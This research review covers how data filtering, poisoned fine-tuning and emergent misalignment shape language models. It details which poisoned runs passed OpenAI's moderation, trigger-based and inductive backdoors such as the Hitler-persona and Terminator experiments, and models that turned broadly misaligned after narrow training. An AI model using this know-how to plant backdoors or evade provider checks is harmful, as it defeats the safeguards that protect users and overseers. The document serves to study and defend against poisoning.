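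The results give little support to the idea that the documents broadly changed the model's values. The preference needed no trigger and lasted through later training, but appeared mainly on questions that resembled the documents. The study also included no training run on filtered data, so we cannot tell from it whether removing text about AI from a larger model's data would change that model's behavior.

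### Filtering out knowledge

Filters have had clearer success at keeping models from learning facts than from acquiring dispositions. *Deep Ignorance* used 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design to test whether removing text on dangerous biology would keep a model ignorant of it. It used published, fairly harmless questions to measure knowledge that stands in for the ability to make biological weapons.

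Filtering lowered the models' scores on these questions without measurably harming their general knowledge. When the researchers made guessing harder by removing the list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to reverse the filter's effect by training the models on the missing subject, but the models resisted relearning throughout 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that other researchers had added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge.

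When given a passage containing the answer, a filtered model could use it about as easily as an unfiltered model could. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore find what the filter had removed. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the forbidden subject, stopped the model from using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

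The researchers also tried adding documents with false biology, expecting them to strengthen the filter. The documents brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the questions, which may be because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. For text about AI, by contrast, adding documents worked better than removing them.

A filter can also remove parts of a document instead of the whole. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained a small classifier to mark the tokens that concern medicine. In one version of the filter, the model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. The other version replaced them with a placeholder, so the model could not read them either.

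Using placeholders spared more useful text than deleting whole documents. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the models kept more of their knowledge of biology, the related subject the researchers wanted to preserve. Filtering also worked better on larger models. With placeholders, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents raised that fraction to about 1/30.

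When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in its error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything doubtful, but the model then loses some other knowledge.

### Why a disposition is harder to remove

A specific fact usually appears in only a small part of the training data, and a model can't easily work it out from the rest. If a filter removes nearly every description of a laboratory method, the model gives wrong answers about it, as the developer intended.

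A model can learn a disposition from many kinds of text, not just a few statements. Even if it has never read about AI, it can learn from novels, history and news that people lie to keep their positions and resist those who would replace them. It needs no more than this to show the same behaviour when asked about shutdown. Removing text about AI therefore removes only one source of the behaviour.

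Removing text also doesn't determine what the model will do instead. A model that lacks a fact gives no answer or invents one, but a model faced with two actions has to choose between them. Without examples of AI systems to guide it, it will rely on something else it has learnt. The filtered model in Tice and colleagues' experiment chose the aligned action about 70% of the time before post-training, so its choices were not random. It had presumably learnt from text about people which actions are usually considered decent. The aligned documents had a larger effect because they showed the model which action to choose.

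Experiments with toxic language support the same conclusion. *Deep Ignorance* examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained in 2025 on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The paper hypothesizes that filtering works for precise knowledge but fails for propensities, which a model can show without knowing anything precise. This fits the evidence so far, but nobody has tested both kinds of filter on the same models with comparable measures.

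The refusal experiment by Rathi and Radford helps to explain the difference. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose medical tokens had been replaced by placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. They suggest that the model only had to separate words it had trained on from words it had not. A model could not identify toxic text this way, because the words in it also appear in harmless sentences. The same is true of deception by an AI system, which can use ordinary, polite words. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filters against misalignment, but they did not test this, and their own explanation gives some reason for doubt.

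### The cost of removing too much

The broad filter on AI text reduced general ability only slightly. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard tests after post-training, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. Each model was trained only once, so this difference could easily be chance. The filtered model's largest loss was five points, on a test of how well models handle the letters within words.

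Adding documents lowered test scores more than removing them did. The model trained with aligned documents throughout averaged 45% and lost 11 points on each of two tests, school science and everyday physical reasoning. The model trained with misaligned documents throughout lost 12 points on the physical reasoning test, so the drop probably wasn't caused by whether the documents showed AI behaving well or badly. Adding aligned documents only in midtraining or at the end kept the average at 47%.

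Before post-training, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on the personality questionnaire's measures of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Its answers were closer to random, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a weak understanding of how an AI system should act. Developers who looked only at this questionnaire would conclude that their filter had made the model less aligned.

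It is unknown whether such a model would also be worse at recognising misconduct. The researchers asked their models what they would do, but did not ask them to judge another AI system's behaviour. A model used to monitor another would need that skill. The medical experiment gives reason for concern, because the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered models but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model that had read almost nothing about AI might similarly recognise the subject but fail to distinguish a routine safety test from sabotage.

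The blocklist would probably also remove the documents that helped most. Many of the aligned documents describe an AI system that weighs the advantages of a harmful action and rejects it, so they contain the same combinations of words as the stories of misconduct. A keyword filter can't detect whether the AI takes the action. A classifier that analyzes the whole document might be able to, though nobody has yet trained models on data filtered that way.

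Combining the broad filter with aligned documents brought only small gains over aligned documents alone. Before post-training, it reduced misaligned answers from 9.2% to 4.2%. After post-training, the combination did slightly better when the model had the standing instruction and slightly worse when it did not. Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering on this scale is not worth the effort or the loss of useful data, but they would still remove some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Those accounts contain specific facts that could help a model avoid detection, and filters have been most successful at removing specific facts.

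## Fine-tuning on poisoned data with and without provider moderation

Bowen and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit research institute FAR.AI, made an early comparison between commercial models with provider moderation and open models without it. They posted the work in 2024 and published it at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in 2025.

The commercial models tested are now old. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. The results describe how these models and their checks behaved in 2024.

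### Three poisoned datasets

Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned. The datasets with any poison therefore had 25 to 100 poisoned examples. The researchers trained each model on its dataset for five epochs.

| Dataset | Threat it represents | Clean examples | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | A customer deliberately removes a model's safety training | Passages from books | Helpful answers to harmful requests |
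| One-sided news | A company collects news articles carelessly and gets a slanted set | Passages from books | Hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden |
| Date-triggered code | An attacker publishes poison where a developer will collect it | Secure code when the request gives one year | Exploitable code when the request gives the next year |

For the news dataset, the researchers had Claude 3, an Anthropic model, write 150 questions about Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They trained on up to 100 of these answers and kept the other 50 questions for testing. They note that any other politician would have worked equally well. The code dataset is a modified version of the one Hubinger's team used in *Sleeper Agents*.

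The datasets only loosely match the threats they are meant to represent. A company that collected news carelessly would have thousands of articles, some of which would contradict the slanted ones. Here the clean examples came from books, so almost nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the hostile answers about Biden. In the contamination case, the researchers acknowledge that an attacker on the open web might only achieve a poison rate orders of magnitude below 0.5%.

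### Harmfulness after training minus harmfulness before

The researchers tested the models trained on harmful answers by giving them 50 requests for help with six kinds of harmful behaviour. GPT-4o mini rated each response from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and scores close to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The scales for the other two datasets ran from −1 to 1. One went from strongly pro-Biden to strongly anti-Biden answers, and the other from good secure code to good exploitable code.

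The main measure is the change in a model's average score:

learned score = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

If a model scored 0.10 before training and 0.45 after, its learned score would be 0.35. Unlike an attack success rate, this score reflects both how often a model complies and how useful its answers are.

Part of a learned score may come from the book passages rather than the poison. Earlier research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's safety training too. The runs with 0% poison could be used to separate the two effects, but the learned score does not subtract their results.

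The formula for the code score, given in the paper's appendix, multiplies a term for vulnerability by a term for quality, and both can be negative. As printed, it gives very bad secure code the same top score as very good exploitable code. If the researchers calculated the scores this way, a model could appear to have learnt the backdoor when it had only become worse at programming.

### Larger open models learned more

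Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from eight series: two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen and one of Yi. No provider checked the data or the results. Earlier evidence on how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning was mixed. They cite a 2023 study by Wan and others in which larger models were more vulnerable to one kind of poison, but the largest of three models was less vulnerable to another.

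The researchers estimated the effect of size with a regression:

learned score = *a* + *r* + *β* × log(number of parameters)

Here *a* is a constant for each model series and *r* is a constant for each poison rate, so *β* mostly reflects differences between larger and smaller models of the same series. A positive *β* means larger models learned more. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

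| Dataset | *β* after one pass | *p*-value | *β* after five passes | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| One-sided news | 0.021 | 0.402 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Date-triggered code | 0.017 | 0.175 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

After five passes, the trend with model size was statistically significant for harmful answers and one-sided news, but not for code. Assuming natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in parameters would add about 0.15 to the amount learned on the harmfulness scale, and the difference between the smallest and largest models would be about 0.24. For one-sided news, the same increase would add about 0.09 on a scale two points wide.

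Gemma 2 was an exception, because its larger versions appeared to learn less. The researchers had not predicted this, and one of the eight series could have stood out by chance, so they used a statistical method that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. After five passes over the training data, the method still gave a 96% probability of a reversed trend for harmful answers and more than 99.9% for one-sided news, but only 64% for code.

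Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, may explain why Gemma 2 is an exception. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, may be unusually vulnerable, while the larger ones are ordinary. The smallest version did learn more than other models of about its size.

Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three datasets at every stage except the first pass on code. The researchers left out the Gemma 2 series after seeing that it went against the trend, so this result is weaker support than it seems.

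The size trend has several possible explanations. Larger models generally learn more from each example, and their safety training may also be easier to remove. Bowen and colleagues propose testing the second explanation by checking whether size matters more for harmful behaviours than for harmless ones. The scoring method could also contribute, because a larger model usually writes more specific and convincing answers and could therefore score higher than a smaller one even if both answered the same share of harmful requests. Comparing refusal rates separately would show how much of the trend comes from larger models refusing less often.

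The researchers also checked whether the advantage of small models disappears when there is very little poison. They found no consistent sign of this, and the results varied between datasets and stages of training. But they tested only poison rates of 0.5% and above, and they could not separate poison rate from poison count because every dataset had the same number of examples. Souly and colleagues later varied the two separately and found that the count mattered more.

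The evidence supports a moderate effect of model size in fine-tuning on small datasets, with at least one exception. This effect may not extend to pretraining, where the brand preferences in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* faded more in larger models after clean tuning. Bowen and colleagues warn that backdoors may become easier to plant and harder to remove as models grow. Their evidence that backdoors may become easier to plant comes from the code dataset, where the trend was weakest.

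### Which commercial models OpenAI blocked

OpenAI did not publish full details of its checks, so the researchers inferred them from their own results and from earlier work. GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to have no special checks on fine-tuning. For GPT-4, OpenAI screened the training data. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it screened the data and then tested the fine-tuned model.

OpenAI blocked none of the GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 runs. The table shows the results for the two newer models. Each cell in the last column covers four runs, one at each poison rate.

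| Dataset | Model | No poison | 0.5% to 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | GPT-4o mini | Blocked | All four blocked |
| Harmful answers | GPT-4o | Allowed | All four blocked |
| One-sided news | GPT-4o mini | Blocked | All four blocked |
| One-sided news | GPT-4o | Blocked | All four allowed |
| Date-triggered code | GPT-4o mini | Allowed | All four allowed |
| Date-triggered code | GPT-4o | Allowed | All four allowed |

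Screening the data stopped only one run, the GPT-4o mini run with 2% one-sided news. All the other blocks came after training. Bowen and colleagues think that a few poisoned examples fall below the threshold for rejecting a dataset, and that a stricter threshold would reject too many harmless ones.

Across all three datasets, OpenAI blocked 12 of the 24 poisoned runs and three of the six clean ones. Results differed between datasets, but the equal overall rates show why counting blocked attacks is not enough to judge moderation. GPT-4o mini failed the check even after training only on book passages, so its later failures are not evidence that the check detected the poison.

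GPT-4o provides better evidence on harmful answers, because OpenAI allowed the clean run and blocked all four poisoned ones. This comparison is still shaky, because OpenAI also blocked GPT-4o after training on the clean version of the news dataset, which likewise consisted entirely of book passages. Harmless fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals enough to put it close to the threshold for being blocked, so that small differences between runs decided the outcome. That would not easily explain why all four runs with hostile answers about Biden passed.

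### Why political bias passed more easily

The models that remained available learned different amounts from each dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful after training on harmful answers. After training on one-sided news, GPT-3.5 Turbo became clearly biased, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score. Most of the models did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at a poison rate of 2%.

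A test with harmful requests can detect a model that explains how to commit a crime, because even one such answer breaks OpenAI's rules. One harsh criticism of a president usually does not, so a tester would have to notice that the model criticises him whatever the question. That would require asking many questions about the same politician and perhaps comparing the answers with those about his opponents. This explanation is inferred from the kind of content involved, since OpenAI did not disclose what its 2024 test contained.

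Another reason the code backdoor would have been difficult to find is that a tester would have had to request code for the right year. OpenAI allowed eight poisoned code runs, but not all of them were moderation failures, because in most of them the model had not learned the planted behaviour and there was little to detect.

### Evidence about values

The models trained on harmful answers complied without any trigger, which is one sign of a changed value. They also answered requests that were not in the training data, though these were of the same general type. A model can behave this way because it has learned to answer whatever a user asks, without aiming to cause harm.

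The political bias also appeared without a trigger, but every test question was about Biden. The researchers did not test whether the models had become hostile to his party or slanted on other subjects. They also did not train the poisoned models further on clean data, so the results do not show whether either change would last.

### Why this is not a clean two-stage test

OpenAI disabled the models that failed its check, so the researchers have no scores for them. Counting disabled models as harmless would measure what customers can use rather than what the models learned. Leaving them out would remove the runs most likely to have high scores.

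OpenAI also used different checks for different models. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo differed in both abilities and safeguards, so either could explain a difference in their results. The results from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no apparent checks, therefore don't show how GPT-4o would have behaved if it had been fine-tuned without checks.

A gap between the open and commercial models would not measure the effect of moderation, because the models also differed in other ways. The researchers trained the open models in compressed form and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, while OpenAI's service used its own procedure. The two groups also started with different safety training, and they can't be matched by size because OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models.

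OpenAI could run a proper test itself by fine-tuning each model on clean and poisoned data, scoring every model before applying its checks, and then recording which ones the checks blocked. This would show how harmful the blocked models were and how many harmless jobs the checks stopped.

In the published results for the two newer models, the customer received no fine-tuned models from the eight runs with harmful answers. The customer did receive models from four of the eight runs with one-sided news, all with GPT-4o, and from all eight runs with date-triggered code, including the one that produced a moderate backdoor.

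### What providers check in 2026

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including violence, hate, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If too many responses in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. No category specifically covers partisan slant or insecure code. The closest to partisan slant is "propaganda", which OpenAI defines as praise or assistance for an ideology that violates its policies.

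OpenAI also screens training files. A customer's forum post, *Fine-tuning blocked*, quotes an error message saying that a file contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The customer complained that the data was harmless and that OpenAI had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5, which fits what Bowen and colleagues inferred about that model.

These checks will soon matter less at OpenAI, because it is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

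Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an undated page that covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, describes two checks. The first screens the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. In the second, after training, Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of content. If the model exceeds a threshold, the customer cannot deploy it. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have permission to adjust Microsoft's other content filters.

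The fixed threshold can stop legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) describes a job that failed because the data contained violent examples, which her organisation needed to train a classifier.

Amazon puts more emphasis on monitoring models in use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated classifiers may examine what users send to a model and what it returns, including when the model is fine-tuned. A fine-tuning job can also fail if automated tests find responses that break the original model developer's rules. Monitoring has an advantage over testing before release because it can examine the response when someone actually uses a trigger, but it still has to recognise that response as harmful.

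A provider's checks can also change without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that the same dataset and settings that had once produced an acceptable model later produced one that failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released a fix. A single report is weak evidence, but it is a reason for experimenters to record when they ran each job and to repeat the clean control alongside the poisoned runs.

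The documentation from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon describes what the checks look for but gives no true-positive or false-positive rates. Later work found that moderation misses some harmful jobs. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) reported that an AI auditor detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning jobs chosen to be hard to catch, with a 1% false-positive rate.

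## Narrow examples with broad effects: emergent misalignment

Bowen and colleagues tested their models for the kinds of behaviour shown in the poisoned examples. Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that no training example shows. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a problem for data filters because a filter designed to detect praise of Nazis will not flag programming exercises.

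### Insecure code and its controls

The training set held 6,000 requests for Python code, each followed by code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The researchers then asked the model open questions on everyday subjects, such as how to make money quickly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the prompt was worded like a coding task.

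Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets, neither of which made the models broadly misaligned. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. This second control is more informative because its answers contain exactly the same flaws as the original dataset. Betley and colleagues proposed that a helpful assistant might write bad code for a teacher, whereas giving it to an unsuspecting user suggests malice, and the model generalises from that malice.

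Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching data can cause some misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a classroom framing like the one in the training data. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either condition, and GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

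In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in eight fields other than code, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers in each field. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect datasets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot by reading, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

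The rate of misaligned answers varies with the model and the training data. Turner and colleagues measured a rate of 40% in an open model with 14 billion parameters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 45% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after training on bad career advice. These studies used different questions and judges, so their figures cannot be used to rank the models.

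All of these datasets came from language models instructed to produce faults. Wang and colleagues also trained models on mistakes people had made naturally, including vulnerable functions from public software and wrong answers to mathematics questions. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Ordinary human errors in training data may therefore be much less dangerous than deliberate ones.

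### Harmless facts and a harmful persona

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* that training a model on obsolete bird names can make it talk as if it lived in the 19th century. They also showed that training on harmless examples can give a model a harmful character.

The researchers wrote 90 questions and answers about personal tastes and biographical details. Each answer was true of Adolf Hitler, but none was harmful or enough to identify him on its own. All 90 questions shared a distinctive formatting instruction, which served as the trigger. The researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples, so that 2.9% of the data was poisoned, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result. The model took on Hitler's persona when the prompt included the trigger, and otherwise called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. When Dubiński and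 colleagues repeated the training, the triggered models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to general questions 11% of the time.

Another experiment used the *Terminator* films, in which the same machine is a killer in the first and a protector in the second. The researchers trained a model only on the protector's benevolent goals. When told it was the year of the first film, the model adopted the killer's goals. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from its existing knowledge. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reprints the paper's abstract, which ends with a warning that such generalisation "may be difficult to avoid by filtering out suspicious data".

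### A judge that knew what to look for

Draganov and colleagues came closest to testing that warning. They tried two filters on known attacks, including the Hitler data and a dataset about Israeli dishes from the same paper, before trying them on their own attack. One filter was a language model acting as a judge. The other compared how often each word occurred in the suspect data and in a reference set.

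| Dataset | Poison removed by judge | Clean data removed by judge | Poison removed by word filter | Clean data removed by word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler persona | 100% | 0.07% | 100% | 0% |
| Israeli dishes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The judge's score is perfect on both, so no poison is left in the data to instill the persona. Draganov and colleagues report only what the filters removed here, but training a model on the data the judge filtered would add little.

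The instructions for the informed version of the judge name the target, explain how the attack works, identify the model that wrote the data, and include examples of what to look for. A real defender would not have this information. A judge told to look for Hitler's life and tastes can flag an answer about music that would otherwise be missed. The word filter was also informed, since its reference set was a clean version of the same data, but it still missed all the examples in the dishes data. The shared formatting of the Hitler questions probably produced unusual word counts that the filter could detect, while the dishes data may not have.

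The result is therefore compatible with the original warning. Someone who knows the attack can recognise the poison, but a defender who doesn't has to guess which of many people or causes the examples might point to.

Draganov and colleagues also have an uninformed version of the judge, which reads 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes and then removes examples that match. They report no result for it on these two datasets. A sample of 1,000 from the original 3,090 examples would contain about 29 of the biographical answers, perhaps enough to reveal a pattern. If the same 90 answers were mixed with a million others, the sample would probably contain none of them. However, nobody has shown that so few answers would still have an effect at that scale.

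The *Terminator* data would be harder still to filter. It contains only good goals, so even an informed judge would have to remove examples of the behaviour a developer wants.

### How much of the data has to be faulty

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect ones. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, while with code it appeared only at 75%.

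Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o with faulty data in code, finance, health and law. Their charts show no effect of faulty code on moral alignment at any share they tested. In the other fields, the effect is noticeable only above 75% faulty data. However, they contradict themselves in the text, calling the effect of 10% to 25% faulty data insignificant in the results section but reporting a tenfold rise in dangerous answers in the discussion. The paper is therefore weak evidence for any exact threshold.

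These thresholds also depend on the questions testers ask. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them both with plain questions and with an instruction to format the answer like code.

| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, code-like layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
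| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On plain questions, the models looked safe even when insecure code made up 90% of their training data. With the code-like layout, some misalignment remained even at 5%. The misaligned answers were as broad as before and had nothing to do with code. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and compare it to an unintended backdoor.

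Wang's models were mildly misaligned on plain questions when trained on 75% insecure code, while Dubiński's were not misaligned on such questions even at 90%. The clean data may explain the difference. Wang's team mixed in secure code, which gives a model no example of good behaviour in conversation. Dubiński's team mixed in conversations, which resemble the test questions and let the model learn to associate bad behaviour with code, much as clean examples taught Clarke's models to associate a habit with its trigger.

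A second dataset shows that close resemblance does not prevent this. It consisted of recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. With a fifth of the recipes poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but up to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

An imperfect filter leaves behind this kind of mixture. If it removes most of the faulty examples from a large, otherwise clean dataset, the model may pass ordinary tests and still misbehave in settings that resemble the examples the filter missed. A model trained on filtered data therefore needs test prompts that resemble the poison as well as general ones. This is an inference from the mixtures, because none of these experiments ran such a filter.

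### A character the model already knows

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model learnt during pretraining. Novels, forums and films contain many characters who give bad advice, and a model has to represent them to predict what they will say next. When a model is fine-tuned on bad advice, strengthening such a character is an easy way to make the training answers more probable, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

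Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. They compared 2.1 million features before and after harmful fine-tuning, then tested which of the 1,000 that had grown most could change the model's behaviour.

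Of the ten features that stood out, the one with the most effect responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm and to parodies of bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting this feature from misaligned models made them behave better. In the main comparison, the amount by which the feature increased after fine-tuning also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one.

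The feature became more active in models trained on only 5% faulty data, even though their answers showed no misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest using it as an early warning of misalignment. The feature may have been detecting the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues later found with code-like prompts, though neither team checked this.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. Because a reward is a single number and contains no text to imitate, this result suggests that the disposition to misalignment was already in the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

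Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and mostly found stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features respond to, but not that removing such stories from pretraining would remove the persona, and Tice and colleagues' experience with text about AI gives some reason to doubt that it would.

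*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether emergent misalignment requires the persona. Nadaf identified a small set of directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training, then blocked them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking an equally large random set changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is the most direct evidence for the persona account, although it comes from one researcher studying one model.

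### Rival explanations

Two results count against the simpler explanation that fine-tuning just wears away safety training. In the controls, fine-tuning on correct data in the same format did not cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learnt to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

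*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a different explanation. The model may mainly have lost its ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent, rather than moved the assistant towards a villain. To distinguish between these explanations, the paper proposes training a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve how it answers questionnaires in the voices of many other characters. If the assistant still turns malicious, collapse is not needed to explain the change.

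Other explanations focus on how models learn. Soligo and colleagues argue that a model learns broad misalignment more easily than a fault confined to one task, so training produces the general solution by default. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the generalisation is surprising, given how similarly the original model represents the training data and the test questions. Both ideas are compatible with the persona account, since a persona the model already has could make the general solution easier to learn.

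It is also unclear how coherent the persona is. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory behind the account does not predict whether fine-tuning produces one stable character, or whether that character explains everything the model does. Wang and colleagues found that the mix of bad behaviour varied with the dataset. Models trained on absurd advice gave more satirical answers, and models trained on insecure code talked more about control.

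### Scoring data by its effect inside the model

If a persona causes the damage, a filter could remove the examples that strengthen it most, however innocent they look. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this in their 2025 work on persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a trait such as evil or flattery. They obtain it by comparing the activations under instructions to be evil with those under instructions to be kind. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score for a training example as:

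score = **v** · [**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y′*)]

Here **v** is the persona vector, *x* the prompt, *y* the answer in the training data and *y′* the answer the model would have given by itself. The function **a** gives the model's activations for a prompt and answer. A high score means the training answer lies further in the direction of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should push the model toward the trait.

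Kowal and colleagues tested this score on four datasets that were half harmful and half benign by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. The score worked well when the harmful data resembled the test, as with bad medical advice. It was less reliable on mathematics with deliberate mistakes, where a simpler version that ignores *y′* sometimes failed entirely. Methods that estimate each example's effect on the model's parameters were more reliable there, but they took nearly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, compared with a little over two minutes for the persona score and one minute for the simpler version.

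The simpler version did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full set raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the safest 5% of the data gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

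### Comparison with filters that read the text

Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores, which estimate each example's effect on the model's misaligned answers, with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. They started with 5,900 examples of bad career advice, used different methods to choose a fifth of them to remove, and trained 12 models for each method.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
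|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The fifth WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| The fifth with the most influence | about 40% |
| The fifth with the least influence | almost 55% |

Reading the text did not identify the worst examples, and the influence scores identified them only partly. If the clean control is treated as roughly zero, removing the most influential fifth of the examples reduced the poison's effect by about 11%. In the last row of the table, removing bad advice that had little influence made the model worse. Those examples seem to have diluted the others.

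This comparison puts WildGuard at a disadvantage because every example was harmful, so it could only rank them. When the researchers made half of the advice good, WildGuard distinguished good advice from bad almost perfectly, and better than the influence scores did. The influence scores were still at least as effective for filtering. Labelling an example as harmful is a different task from predicting how much it will change the model.

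Paulo and colleagues calculated influence scores from the answers of a model that was already misaligned, so a defender would have to train the misaligned model first and know which questions expose the misalignment. The scores also worked best on the model that produced them. Persona vectors require only the original model, but someone has to name the trait in advance.

A filter using either kind of score could still fail if it missed a small share of the poison. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, or 295 examples, produced as much misalignment as training on all of it, while 1% was not enough. If those numbers held with clean data mixed in, a filter would have to catch more than 95% of the bad advice to reduce misalignment on its own.

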